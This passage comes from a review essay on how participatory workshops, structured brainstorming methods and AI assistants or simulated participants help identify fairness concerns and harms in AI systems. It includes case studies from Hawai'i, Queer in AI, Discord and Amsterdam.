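Thirteen of the 18 participants wanted to protect people based on attributes beyond those the law protects, such as having more than two dependants. One participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas experts who test models on this dataset usually protect only young applicants.

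The participants' most common procedural demand was to leave certain information out of the model. Nine people wrote ten criteria of this kind. However, a model can still produce unequal results without that information. Suppose a bank removes sex from its data and its model accepts 80 per cent of full-time workers and 40 per cent of part-time workers. If 60 out of 100 women and 20 out of 100 men work part-time, the model accepts 56 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men. Eight of the Glasgow participants also wrote criteria about results, which could reveal such a gap if they compared men and women. Four wrote only procedural criteria and would not have noticed it.

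### Teachers, queer researchers and heart patients

Public schools in Hawai'i must include Hawaiian language and culture in their teaching, and many teachers now use chatbots to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O'ahu. Participants looked at real AI output, including a maths problem about picking pineapples, a simulated Captain Cook who presented his voyages as feats of navigation, and images of a Hawaiian classroom and a traditional bamboo stamp. They then sketched tools to help them detect problems.

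Zhao and colleagues identified five cultural concerns. Participants found that AI systems made mistakes about Hawaiian stories and language, relied on clichés, told history from a Western point of view, left out much of the islands' diversity, and presented a living culture as a thing of the past. These concerns are mostly about portrayal, so they fall under interactional justice, and comparing selection rates would not reveal any of them.

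An outsider could easily have misjudged some of the examples. One teacher noticed that a generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom included no white children, although they made up perhaps 30 per cent of the school's pupils. A developer might be pleased with the same picture because every child in it looks Polynesian.

The teachers' idea for checking sources also depended on local knowledge. Participants in the fourth workshop, which included teachers from a Hawaiian-language programme, wanted to know who had written a source and also who had taught the author, which an ordinary citation would not show. Practitioners interpret the same proverb differently, so these teachers decide whether to trust an interpretation partly by asking where it came from.

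Queer in AI, an organisation of queer people who work on AI, has run its own workshops. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute session at a 2025 conference, in which 16 queer people with AI backgrounds worked in four groups. Each group examined an invented system: a therapy chatbot for queer young people, a free chatbot that sells personalised advertising, a filter for sexually explicit images, or an operation that pays people to label hateful content. Participants sorted the harms into four categories that other researchers had developed for risks to children online. These cover the content people see, the conduct a system encourages, the contact it creates or cuts off, and the contract, or terms, people have to accept.

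The group that examined the therapy chatbot worried that it would learn from old transcripts to treat queer identities as an illness. They also thought it might be worth the risk for someone who could not safely see a human therapist. The group with the image filter wanted to know who had defined "sexually explicit", since the definition could cause the system to remove pictures of drag performers and transgender people. The fourth group considered queer workers who must read abuse of people like themselves all day, and who may live in countries where complaining would expose them to prosecution.

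*Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 11 heart-failure patients worked on a tool to help clinicians decide whether someone who arrives at an emergency department can safely go home. The patients took an online course, attended a webinar and then met for two days. Two groups, working separately, both redesigned the tool for patients instead of clinicians.

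The patients wanted the tool to consider the whole person as well as the test results, and to describe the risk in words with clear next steps instead of giving a number. It would make a prediction only when it could do so reliably, and patients would decide how much they wanted to know. Because the prediction concerned their own risk of dying, the patients also included emotional safeguards.

A doctor with a crowded waiting room may still want the number that the patients disliked. The hospital could show doctors and patients different information, but it would then have two designs to test. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues conclude that a purely technical process would have missed the patients' ideas. This is plausible, especially for the emotional safeguards, but they did not test it by giving engineers or doctors the same task.

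### Is it the participants or the exercise?

Asking different groups the same questions is the best way to isolate the effect of who takes part. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, a survey of 743 people representative of the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. On average, the practitioners considered values such as fairness and privacy less important than the public did, and ranked them differently. This supports the common worry that a development team's priorities differ from those of the people it serves.

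The survey also complicates the usual advice about whom to invite. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than others did, but the people most likely to put fairness first were those with liberal political views, not those who had experienced discrimination. People who have experienced discrimination may still be better at recognising it in a particular system, which a survey about general values cannot test. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the public's priorities may have changed since.

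The Hawai'i workshops provide a smaller comparison, because all four groups saw the pineapple problem after the same introduction. Their reactions differed, almost certainly because of what they already knew. Most participants found it offensive, since pineapple plantations were part of the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some in the second workshop said they "don't see it being biased". Participants in that workshop had not heard of the bamboo stamp either, so they could not tell that the AI had drawn it wrongly. A Native Hawaiian participant in the fourth workshop rejected the same pictures and predicted that many new teachers from the mainland would use them without questioning them.

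There is also good evidence that the design of the exercise affects which concerns come up. In the earlier credit-rating negotiation, participants could choose only from measures of results. In the Glasgow study, similar people considered the same type of decision but could also make rules about procedure, and 12 of the 18 did. The people in the first study may well have had the same concerns but no way to express them. The Glasgow tool was also limited, to a model's inputs and results, so anyone whose main concern was a condescending rejection letter would have had trouble turning that concern into a criterion.

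An earlier Queer in AI workshop deliberately used two different exercises. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes how nine teams at a conference in 2022 discussed "bias bounties", in which a company invites the public to find harmful output and scores the submissions. Six teams met in person, chose an AI system and listed the harms it might do to queer people. The other three met online, where they criticised and expanded an existing framework for classifying harms.

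Dennler and colleagues write that all the teams arrived at similar critiques. All nine discussed harms to queer people, such as software that forces them into fixed categories, but the published quotations suggest that the teams also differed. Every comment attributed to a team about systems imposing majority norms or misallocating resources came from the in-person teams, while every such comment about who should own a bounty, or whether bounties work at all, came from the online teams. This may be because the in-person teams started with a system, whereas the online teams started with the assessment and so discussed who runs it. The online format or the particular people could also explain the split.

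Agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it seems when they have all done the same exercise. All four groups at the 2025 workshop traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data, but their worksheet had questions about who decided that the problem needed solving and whose data the system included. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have steered the groups towards similar findings. Similarly, the two groups of heart patients had taken the same course and worked through activities based on the same principles. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if a differently organised workshop had led to the same design.

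The choice of examples can have a similar effect. Nakao and colleagues deliberately gave Jennifer Clary nearly the same details as Mark Benson, so it is not surprising that participants asked for a way to compare similar applicants. All the examples in the Hawai'i workshops concerned local life and history. Participants also mentioned cheating by students and job losses, but Zhao and colleagues focused their analysis on culture. Their five concerns are a good guide to how AI can misrepresent Hawai'i, but they do not show that misrepresentation is what worries teachers most.

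Stumpf and colleagues nearly made a proper comparison by repeating the loan workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. However, they gave the bank's employees a real dataset and a diagram of causes and effects instead of the four invented applicants, so any difference between the employees' concerns and the borrowers' could be due to either the job or the exercise. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to give both exercises to both groups.

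### Imagining other people's lives

Kiva's employees had to speak for borrowers and lenders as well as themselves. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that they had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and that involving borrowers around the world raised logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. Local lending partners already talk to borrowers, though, and the researchers suggest working with such organisations in future. They also suggest letting people contribute remotely in their own time, which would help borrowers in distant time zones.

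Employees have knowledge that borrowers lack. One Kiva employee pointed out that requests for money follow a predictable pattern, which might help Kiva decide when a loan needs more attention. A borrower sees only one loan and cannot know whether others in the same position are doing better. Employees who deal with different groups can also see that promoting one loan leaves less space for another. But they are less likely than borrowers to know what it is like to need a smiling photograph to get a loan while your business is failing.

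In the Glasgow study, 13 of the 18 participants deliberately considered how the model might treat others, most commonly by thinking of well-known prejudices, such as those against women or older people. Five drew on their own disadvantages. One of them, who had been rejected for being an immigrant, wanted to prevent bias based on nationality or race. Imagining someone else's position seems to work reasonably well for well-known prejudices, but it works badly for something like the bamboo stamp, when people do not know enough to realise that they are missing anything.

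Personas, whether people or AI models write them, may help participants think of more possible concerns, but they do not show which ones actually happen. Organisers can at least record whether each concern comes from someone's own experience, from dealing with affected people at work, or from imagination. If no participant has experienced the most serious concerns on the board, the organisers can next invite people who may have.

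Affected people cannot identify every fairness concern either. One of the British loan applicants did not know what a credit score of 921 meant, and heart patients cannot tell from their own experience how often a prediction is wrong. Holding workshops with both affected people and experts may fill these gaps, or it may lead affected people to defer to the experts. CoFAIR avoids this deference by holding separate workshops, but someone then has to reconcile the results.

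### The burden of speaking for a group

Taking part can also put affected people at risk. Teams at the 2022 Queer in AI workshop warned that reporting a harm could reveal a person's sexuality or gender identity to people who might use it against them. People looking for harmful output also have to read it, and one team asked whether it is exploitative to require people to experience bias in order to report it. The teams recommended anonymous reports, clear warnings and extra protection for young people.

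Payment can compensate people for their time, but it does not remove the other risks of taking part. The Hawai'i teachers received a $40 gift card for an hour after school. Some of those from the Hawaiian-language programme were reluctant to put their materials online because people hostile to Hawaiian culture might misuse them. A tool for tracing sources would need such materials, so the teachers who could contribute most to it would also face the greatest risk.

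The teachers with the most cultural knowledge might also have the most work to do. Zhao and colleagues propose a system in which less experienced teachers flag doubtful output and pass it to someone with more cultural knowledge. This is sensible, because the people who recognised a badly drawn stamp should have more say about it than those who had never seen one. But if 20 teachers each flag three items a week and only two colleagues can check them, each of them has 30 to review a week. Zhao and colleagues recognise the danger of leaving this work to marginalised people, and suggest that newcomers learn by watching experts and gradually take on harder tasks.

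A single representative cannot express a community's disagreements. The Hawai'i groups disagreed even on who should run an auditing tool. Participants in one workshop preferred state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third were interested in leaving it to each school. If the organisers had invited one Native Hawaiian teacher to a meeting of engineers, the engineers might have mistaken that teacher's views for what Hawaiians in general wanted.

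The selection of participants can also hide divisions within a group. Both Queer in AI workshops took place at AI conferences, so they left out queer people who could not attend or had no connection with the field. Pranav and colleagues did not collect demographic information, so they cannot say how far the participants differed in race, disability or class. However, because the workshops used invented systems, participants could discuss how a chatbot might expose someone without saying whether it had happened to them.

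### Training before the session

People may also find it hard to criticise a system they do not understand. MAMMOth, a European research project developing a toolkit to detect and reduce bias in AI, therefore offered training to participants from vulnerable and marginalised groups. They learned some basic terms and how AI could affect them, then evaluated its use in loan decisions, face recognition at passport gates and searches for academic citations. The organisers hoped the training would help participants explain their own views clearly.

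There is a good case for training participants, because someone who does not know that a passport gate compares a face with a stored photograph may blame a failed match on bad luck. Training can also change the role people expect to play. The heart patients were used to giving opinions on things others had already made, and they became more ambitious once they felt free to design. The course may have helped, but so might the two days of working together.

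Training can also teach participants what they are supposed to find. MAMMOth's researchers define bias as prejudice in a decision for or against a person or group. A traveller given this definition might report that the gate rejects dark-skinned people more often, but not that the guard who came to help was rude, thinking that only the first complaint counts. Yet the guard's rudeness is a matter of interactional justice and may have been just as upsetting.

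The Glasgow participants averaged 89 out of 100 in a quiz on fairness concepts, so people without a technical background can learn the material in one session. However, the researchers who taught them the concepts also wrote the quiz, and a high score does not show that training improved the concerns they raised or that their criteria would protect anyone better.

Participants in the Glasgow session described fairness in their own words before they heard about the experts' measures, which is a useful precaution. Other organisers could ask people to write down their concerns before the training and again afterwards. A concern that appears only on the second list may be one the training helped the person recognise, or it may be the trainer's own view. To help tell which, the facilitator can ask the person for an example from their own life.

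## Can structured exercises or AI models improve a session, or replace participants?

Groups also usually come up with more concerns when people write them down before anyone speaks. In an open discussion, only one person can talk at a time, and some people keep quiet because they fear the others' judgement. Psychologists have studied this loss of ideas since the 1950s, mostly with students and on topics unrelated to AI.

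### Why open discussion loses ideas

In 18 of the 22 experiments listed in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987), people working alone produced more ideas in total than the same number of people talking in a group. The other four experiments all used pairs and found no difference. In each experiment, the researchers pooled the ideas of the people who worked alone and removed duplicates. The experiments tested a claim by Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

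To find the cause, Diehl and Stroebe asked 60 psychology students, in groups of four, to suggest ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some students sat together. Others sat in separate rooms, where a panel of lights showed who was speaking, and some of the students in separate rooms had to wait until every light was off before they spoke.

| Arrangement | Had to wait for others to finish? | Heard the others? | Different ideas per four people in 15 minutes |
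|---|---|---|---|
| Together at a table | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, no earphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, as in an ordinary individual session | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait roughly halved the number of ideas, even for students who could not hear what the others said. A shortage of time does not explain this, because people talked for only 73 per cent of the session at the table. Each arrangement had just three groups, but the difference is large and fits the earlier experiments.

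Fear of judgement had a smaller effect. In another of their experiments, some students who expected an individual assessment were also told that judges and fellow students would evaluate their ideas. These students produced 66 ideas rather than 102 when they worked alone, and 40 rather than about 53 when they worked in groups. Managers can refuse people promotions, which these evaluators could not, so a workshop with managers in the room may lose more ideas.

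When participants write their ideas down, they don't have to wait for a turn to speak. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010), 44 students invented products in groups of four, sometimes together for 30 minutes and sometimes alone for ten minutes and then together for 20. Starting alone produced about three times as many ideas, and panels of business students and potential customers rated them higher on average. Under both arrangements, the groups judged their own ideas poorly, and their rankings barely matched the panels'. The number and range of ideas matter even more in a harms workshop than in product development, because the workshop needs a list without serious gaps rather than one outstanding idea.

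Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, recommend writing ideas on slips of paper and alternating group work with time alone. They also advise people to keep suggestions short and avoid stories, which is doubtful advice for a session on harms. A job seeker may need five minutes to explain how a fake employer obtained her passport. Her account counts as one idea, but shortening it to "scams" would make it as useless to a developer as the one-word notes from the Finnish port workshop.

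An online whiteboard can bring back part of the problem by showing everyone's notes as they appear. In the experiment reported in *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation*, groups that saw other people's ideas produced fewer of their own, in fewer categories. Organisers can hide the notes until everyone has finished, then let the group read them and write silently again, so that people can follow up what others noticed.

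### The futures wheel

Silent writing gives people time to think but no guidance on what to consider. The futures wheel directs their attention to indirect consequences. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) explains the method, which Glenn invented as a student in 1971.

The group writes a change, such as "companion chatbots are common", in the middle of a large sheet. The leader asks what would follow directly, and writes the answers in a ring around it. The leader then tells the group to forget the centre and asks what would follow from each answer in turn. These answers form a second ring, and the group can go on to a third.

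In one possible chain of effects, people who live alone talk to a chatbot every evening, some of them stop going to a local club, and the club closes for lack of members. The remaining members lose their weekly company even though they never used a chatbot. A user story would be unlikely to include them, because the usual template starts with a person's role in relation to the system.

Chains also become more speculative as they get longer. If each of the three steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the club has a one-in-eight chance of closing (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), but the closure takes up as much of the sheet as the first step. Glenn acknowledges that the wheel can blur differences in timing and probability and lead a group to mistake a correlation for a cause.

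Some leaders therefore add a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. Peter Wagschal, whom Glenn quotes, defends this "rule of unanimity" as a restraint on speculation. But in a harms workshop, it would let one sceptic exclude a harm that another participant has experienced. For instance, a teacher who had never heard of the Hawaiian bamboo stamp could have blocked the complaint about it. Glenn also describes a faster version, in which the group writes everything down first and edits afterwards. That version suits a harms workshop better, especially if the group keeps disputed entries and marks them as disputed.

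Contradictions can be worth keeping too. A consultant drew a wheel with the US National Security Agency about the agency's growing dependence on software, and it contained both "more control" and "less control". Glenn suggests that such a pair can reveal a critical issue, in this case how managers might react differently to the same event.

### Empathy maps and card games

An empathy map describes one person. In Gray's *Empathy Map Canvas* (2017), the team first decides who the person is, what situation they are in and what they need to do. It then fills in what the person sees, says, does and hears, and finally what they think and feel, including their fears and hopes.

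Suppose the person is a widower of 74 who uses a companion chatbot. He sees advertisements for it and says it is "a bit of fun". He talks to it for two hours a night and hears from his daughter that this is unhealthy. Privately, he thinks the chatbot would be hurt if he stopped. A survey might have recorded only his "bit of fun" remark. The difference between what he says and what he thinks suggests that the software may harm him by making him feel guilty about leaving.

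But nobody has met this widower, and Gray's prompts ask "What have we heard them say?" and, directly below, "What can we imagine them saying?", so evidence and guesswork can end up in the same box. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt someone else's perspective helps them judge that person's thoughts and feelings. It concludes that accuracy requires "getting perspective, not taking perspective". *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of related research, likewise recommends asking the person directly, and adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. A team could mark the imagined entries in a different colour and ask real widowers about them.

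Players also imagine users in Judgment Call, a card game that Stephanie Ballard and colleagues published in 2019. They write invented reviews of a product, such as a one-star review from someone whose privacy the product has invaded. The *Responsible & Inclusive Cards* of 2023 contain questions about stakeholders, outcomes and governance. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia observe in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) that such exercises help teams identify risks and dilemmas but do not cover the full range of impacts and remedies that an impact assessment requires.

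### Testing an AI assistant in fifteen workshops

Govers and colleagues studied whether an AI assistant would help groups already using a structured exercise. They recruited 82 people from universities and companies in Cambridge, Oxford and London, all with at least a bachelor's degree and most with some knowledge of AI. Groups of four to seven worked on an online whiteboard and imagined they worked for the company that made the system. They listed the system's effects, sorted them into benefits and risks, and proposed ways to prevent or reduce the risks.

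Five workshops with 28 people shaped the assistant. The first two groups had no AI and described what they would want from it. The researchers then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to build a tool that posted its own ideas every few minutes. The next three groups found this intrusive, and one participant called it "patronising". In the final version, the tool offered hints or ideas when asked, grouped similar notes, and looked up real incidents related to the risks on the board.

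Ten more workshops, with 54 new participants, tested the final version. In six, participants considered a companion chatbot using the futures wheel, empathy mapping or a blank board. For each method, one group had the AI tool and one did not. In the other four, participants considered a system for monitoring patients and allocating kidneys for transplant, using only the futures wheel or empathy mapping, again with and without the AI tool.

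Five raters then scored every benefit, risk and mitigation. They came from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. They judged how plausible, probable, unusual, imaginative and easy to engage with each item was. They also scored the size of each benefit, the severity of each risk and the likely effectiveness of each mitigation. Before and after the session, participants answered questions about their feelings.

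| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits, risks and mitigations | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Uniqueness of risks to this use (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
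| Participants' anxiety (1–5) | 1.77 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |
| Confidence in assessing risks (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |

For the chatbot, the groups with AI produced 242 items, 48 per cent more than the 163 from the groups without it. Raters scored the AI groups' items higher on most measures, though not generally on originality. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas in the study came directly from the AI. If that held for the chatbot groups, people wrote at least about 180 of the 242 items themselves, slightly more than the groups without AI produced. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the AI's suggestions.

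The results for kidney allocation are weaker. Govers and colleagues report 22 per cent more items with AI, but their published counts give an increase of 41 per cent. The groups with AI also had three more members, so items per person rose only from about nine to about ten. The risks were more specific to the system and the mitigations slightly more effective, but most other scores did not clearly differ. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. That is plausible, since their participants resembled a software team, not transplant surgeons or patients. A newer model with more medical knowledge might also do better.

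Even the chatbot result needs another trial. Only one group worked with each combination of system, method and tool, so a particularly talkative or knowledgeable group could account for some of the difference. The thousands of ratings do not rule this out, because they all concern the work of a few groups.

The lower anxiety is also less clearly a good result than the researchers suggest. After using the tool, participants were more willing to recommend the chatbot to a close friend or relative. One said that the exercise had highlighted how hard developers were trying to reduce the risks. Participants may have become more comfortable with the chatbot because they had found good remedies, but the exercise could equally have reassured them too much.

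Neither exercise was consistently better than the other in the study. For the chatbot, raters gave risks from empathy mapping an average plausibility score of 4.03, compared with 3.72 for those from the blank board. The average for risks from the wheel fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.32 in the third, as one would expect of longer chains. But for kidney allocation, raters judged risks from the wheel's first ring more severe than those from empathy mapping, with averages of 3.95 and 3.30. A team worried about a few grave consequences might reasonably choose the wheel.

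Participants liked the tool best for work they found boring. They regularly used it to group notes, and several also wanted it to take notes or summarise the discussion. They generally preferred to think of their own ideas first and turned to the AI when they got stuck or ran short of time. One noticed that the group became "less critical of what the tool said" when people were in a hurry. As the votes at SEEK showed, merging cards can change which concern wins, so participants should check the AI's groups before they vote.

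### Tools that draft the harms

Earlier tools mostly did the part of the work that these participants wanted to keep for themselves. AHA! (2023) generated examples of harms for someone assessing an AI system. Farsight (2024) helped people writing prompts for a prototype by drawing a branching diagram of whom the finished application might affect and how. ExploreGen (2025) suggested uses of a technology and their risks, and RiskRAG (2025) helped write risk reports. Another tool, AI Design, fills in a draft impact assessment. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight tools of this kind and found that all supported individuals and none was designed for group discussion. Companies now sell software that combines futures wheels or empathy maps with AI-generated risks, but Govers and colleagues found no published test of whether the AI improves the results.

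Researchers have also had several AI agents criticise one another's drafts. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) gave four agents, all running Google's Gemini-1.5-flash, the roles of requirements engineer, quality inspector, ethics advocate and documentation assistant. The engineer wrote ethical requirements from a short description of a system, then revised them after the inspector and the advocate objected. The researchers compared the results with requirements from an interview with one specialist for each system.

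For an app that translates Saudi Sign Language, the agents covered 7 of the specialist's 13 requirements, while a single prompt to the same model covered 8. For a fake-review detector, the agents covered 7 of 8 and the single prompt covered 6. The agents' main advantage was in the sign-language case, where they added 12 relevant requirements that neither of the other methods had produced, compared with one added by the single prompt.

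These are useful first drafts, and the process needs little more than a description of the system. But a high score would mean only that the software had matched one specialist in a 30- to 40-minute interview, not that the list contained what deaf people would have said about the app. Both this study and the 2023 comparison of GPT-4's user stories with those of four experts suggest that a model is good at extending a list, but neither shows whether the listed harms happen.

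### Simulated participants

A more ambitious use of AI is to have a model speak as an affected person. In the simplest version, which the SEEK researchers proposed, the model writes a persona for human participants to adopt. The model can also take on the role itself, answering questions or joining a discussion. Delgado and colleagues found that some participatory AI projects already relied on human or algorithmic "proxies for participation" because they lacked the time or money to involve the people themselves.

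There are practical reasons to try simulating participants with AI models. Govers and colleagues paid each participant £20, and organisers also have to find people, book rooms and agree on dates. A model can produce a hundred personas in minutes, including kinds of people recruiters would not find in time, such as a rural job seeker with a rare disability. Simulation can also spare people some distress, since a model could go through much of a system's abusive output first.

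Simulated answers can also resemble real ones. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how Argyle and colleagues gave language models demographic backstories and reproduced the spread of answers within groups of real people. Park and colleagues based their simulated people on two-hour interviews with a thousand individuals. That method is promising, but it still requires recruiting real people and interviewing them for about 2,000 hours in total. Matching a group's overall pattern of answers is also easier than finding an unusual harm. A simulation could get the opinions of 200 job applicants about right and still miss that the application form rejects one applicant's surname.

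Models' answers may also be too accurate to stand in for those of participants. Aher and colleagues, whose work *UnexpectedParrots* also covers, reproduced several classic experiments but found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which a model's answers were more accurate than people's. This could hide harms that depend on confusion. For example, a simulated loan applicant might never need to ask what a credit score means.

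Direct comparisons with real people give more reasons for caution. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested GPT-4o as a stand-in for 30 people in a study of software that learns a person's preferred writing style. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in both the model's writing and its judgements, which prevented it from simulating people accurately. The task had little to do with harm, GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and Gröner and Chiou present the study as a case analysis, not a verdict on simulation.

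*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a larger comparison that is closer to the purpose of a harms workshop. The research, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, had 3,200 participants across 16 identities. The researchers told language models to answer as a member of a particular group, then measured whether the answers were closer to those of people inside the group or outside it. They concluded that such models can "misportray and flatten" identity groups. For example, a model may describe blindness as a sighted person imagines it, or give every blind person much the same opinion. The Hawai'i teachers could not agree on who should run an auditing tool, and a single simulated teacher would not have shown that disagreement.

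Better models may reduce these errors, but they would not solve the problem of consent. A refugee who attends a workshop can decline a question, withdraw, or complain that the organisers have misreported her. Nobody has agreed to be the simulated refugee, and nobody will notice if the final report changes the simulated answers. A model can write an objection to the whole system if prompted, but the project leader can delete it without having to refuse a real person.

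Labels help prevent people from mistaking simulated concerns for real ones. Govers and colleagues built a tool that could add an invented quotation to an empathy map, in the voice of a persona the group had chosen, but it marked AI-generated notes with a special symbol. Without the symbol, a project leader reading the board a month later might think a customer had said the quotation.

Simulation is easier to defend as a way to test questions before a workshop. *UnexpectedParrots* proposes putting questions to simulated people from different demographic groups and reading the models' reasoning to see whether they all understood each question as intended. An organiser might discover that some people think "Have you ever felt excluded by a job advertisement?" is about qualifications, and reword it.

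## What do project leaders do with the results?

Whatever method a workshop uses to list concerns, the project leader has to turn each one into work that a team can finish and check. This takes several steps, and a concern can get lost at any of them.

In this example, a job seeker whose first language is not English skips many vacancies because she cannot tell whether the employer would accept imperfect English. The table shows what happens to her concern at a job site that summarises advertisements. The figures and dates are illustrative.

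| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Story | As a non-native English speaker, I want to know whether imperfect English is acceptable so that I don't rule myself out |
| Requirement | If an advertisement gives the level of English needed, the summary must report it correctly. If not, the summary must not suggest one |
| Test | Two reviewers check 400 summaries. At least 190 of the 200 for advertisements that give a level must be correct, and no more than 2 of the other 200 may invent one |
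| Owner | The product owner for summaries |
| Deadline | 31 March |
| Report back | By 14 April, participants receive the test results and the reasons for anything the company refused |

Writing the test raises questions that the user story left open. A pass mark of 190 out of 200 allows ten mistakes, but some mistakes are worse than others. If a summary wrongly says a job requires fluent English, a job seeker misses a job she could have had. If it is too lenient, she wastes one application. The team could set a stricter limit for the first kind of mistake. With 190 correct out of 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 91 and 97 per cent, so a company that needs to be sure of 95 per cent should raise the pass mark or check more summaries.

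The tool could pass this test and still not help her much. If only one advertisement in five mentions the level of English, even perfect summaries won't tell her what the other four require. The company would have to add a question about English to the form employers use to post vacancies, and a different team probably runs that form. Her story needs two requirements, one for the summaries and one for the form, each with its own owner. Finally, people like her should read a few summaries and say whether they would know to apply.

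Reporting back takes the least effort of any step, yet none of the SEEK participants interviewed months later could recall seeing the workshop's notes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation, and SocietyInside consulted more than 300 people and groups before writing *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), which concentrates on this stage. The guide advises organisers to settle in advance who will respond to the recommendations, in what form and when. It also advises the organisation to record what it refuses and why, tell the participants, and listen to their reaction before releasing the product. The guide has much less on measuring whether a change worked, and most of its evaluation questions are about the consultation itself.

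### Discord's consultation on harassment

ECNL piloted the guide with Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Discord's safety team builds models that flag and moderate harassment, and the pilot focused on teenagers. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) lists consultations between June 2024 and February 2025 at events in Amsterdam, Lisbon and Taipei, at Discord's head office in San Francisco, and online with young people. Grants from two foundations paid for ECNL's work, and Discord covered travel, venues and payments to participants.

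Participants explained that teenage slang changes weekly, that sarcasm can reverse a message's meaning, and that what sounds like abuse may be banter between teammates. In *Designing safer player spaces with AI*, Discord sensibly concludes that it needs to keep updating its training data, allow for languages that the data under-represents, and avoid flagging harmless messages. Discord could turn each of these into a test. For example, young players could label a fresh sample of flagged messages every month, and the company could publish how often its model had mistaken a joke for abuse.

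Discord does not announce any such test or name a product that it changed. It says it is "actively reviewing" the findings. ECNL is more positive and believes that starting early allowed its input to influence "multiple product areas", but it does not name them either. According to ECNL and SocietyInside, Discord had committed by October 2025 to using the feedback in its products and reporting on the changes. ECNL could not force Discord to do this, and it did not intend the pilot as an audit.

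The early start may explain some of the vagueness, since participants cannot ask for changes to a feature that does not exist yet. But if Discord's moderation improves, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the consultation contributed. A dated list of recommendations, each marked as adopted, refused or undecided, would largely solve this problem.

### Amsterdam's scan bikes

ECNL's other pilot is easier to trace. Amsterdam was developing a bicycle with cameras that could recognise and locate building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets in the street. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Object Recognition Public Space*, the city did this because heavy objects can cause weak bridges and quay walls to collapse.

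The City of Amsterdam (2024) reports that it surveyed 862 residents in August 2023, held a kick-off meeting with ten residents and representatives of five research institutions in February 2024, and ran design sessions from April to June that year. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes a focus group of about 40 people and a citizen panel of 15, chosen to include both supporters and critics of AI. The city set aside €30,000 for participation.

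| What residents raised | What the city did | Who reports the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People should be able to recognise the bike | Added lights and stickers | ECNL and SocietyInside |
| The city should collect and keep less data | Changed its rules for keeping data | ECNL |
| Scanning raises concerns about surveillance | Adjusted when, where and how often the bike scans | ECNL |
| Microsoft Teams is inconvenient | Switched to email and WhatsApp | ECNL |
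| Perhaps the bike should not exist | Allowed the discussion but kept the project, which the register lists as "in use" | ECNL; Algorithm Register |

The change to data storage is important but hard to assess. Residents and researchers discussed four options, ranging from storing many images to storing only the locations of objects. The city's summary does not identify the option it chose, and ECNL does not give the old or new rules, so a resident who had argued for storing only locations could not tell from either account whether the city had agreed.

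The lights and stickers are easy to check, but they are only a means of informing people. When researchers observed the bike in the street in July 2024, they found that many residents were not fully aware of what it did. The city could test the stickers by asking 100 passers-by what the bike was recording. If most thought it was checking parking permits, the city would have adopted the recommendation without solving the problem.

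The project team also wrote down residents' concerns word for word and linked them to design decisions, or explained why it could not accommodate a preference. Records like these let readers catch distortions like those in the Finnish port stories. The city added a document to its formal decision process so that the officials in charge would see the residents' concerns and the team's response.

Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in the pilot's success. Still, ECNL reports that participation added months to the usual timetable, and that some people thought it was slowing development without improving the result. ECNL also reports that residents came to trust the city more, but it gives no figures.

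### Amsterdam's welfare model

Over the same period, Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, an AI system that could do much more harm. It scored welfare applications to decide which ones needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes unannounced, and even a mistaken investigation can delay money that someone needs for rent.

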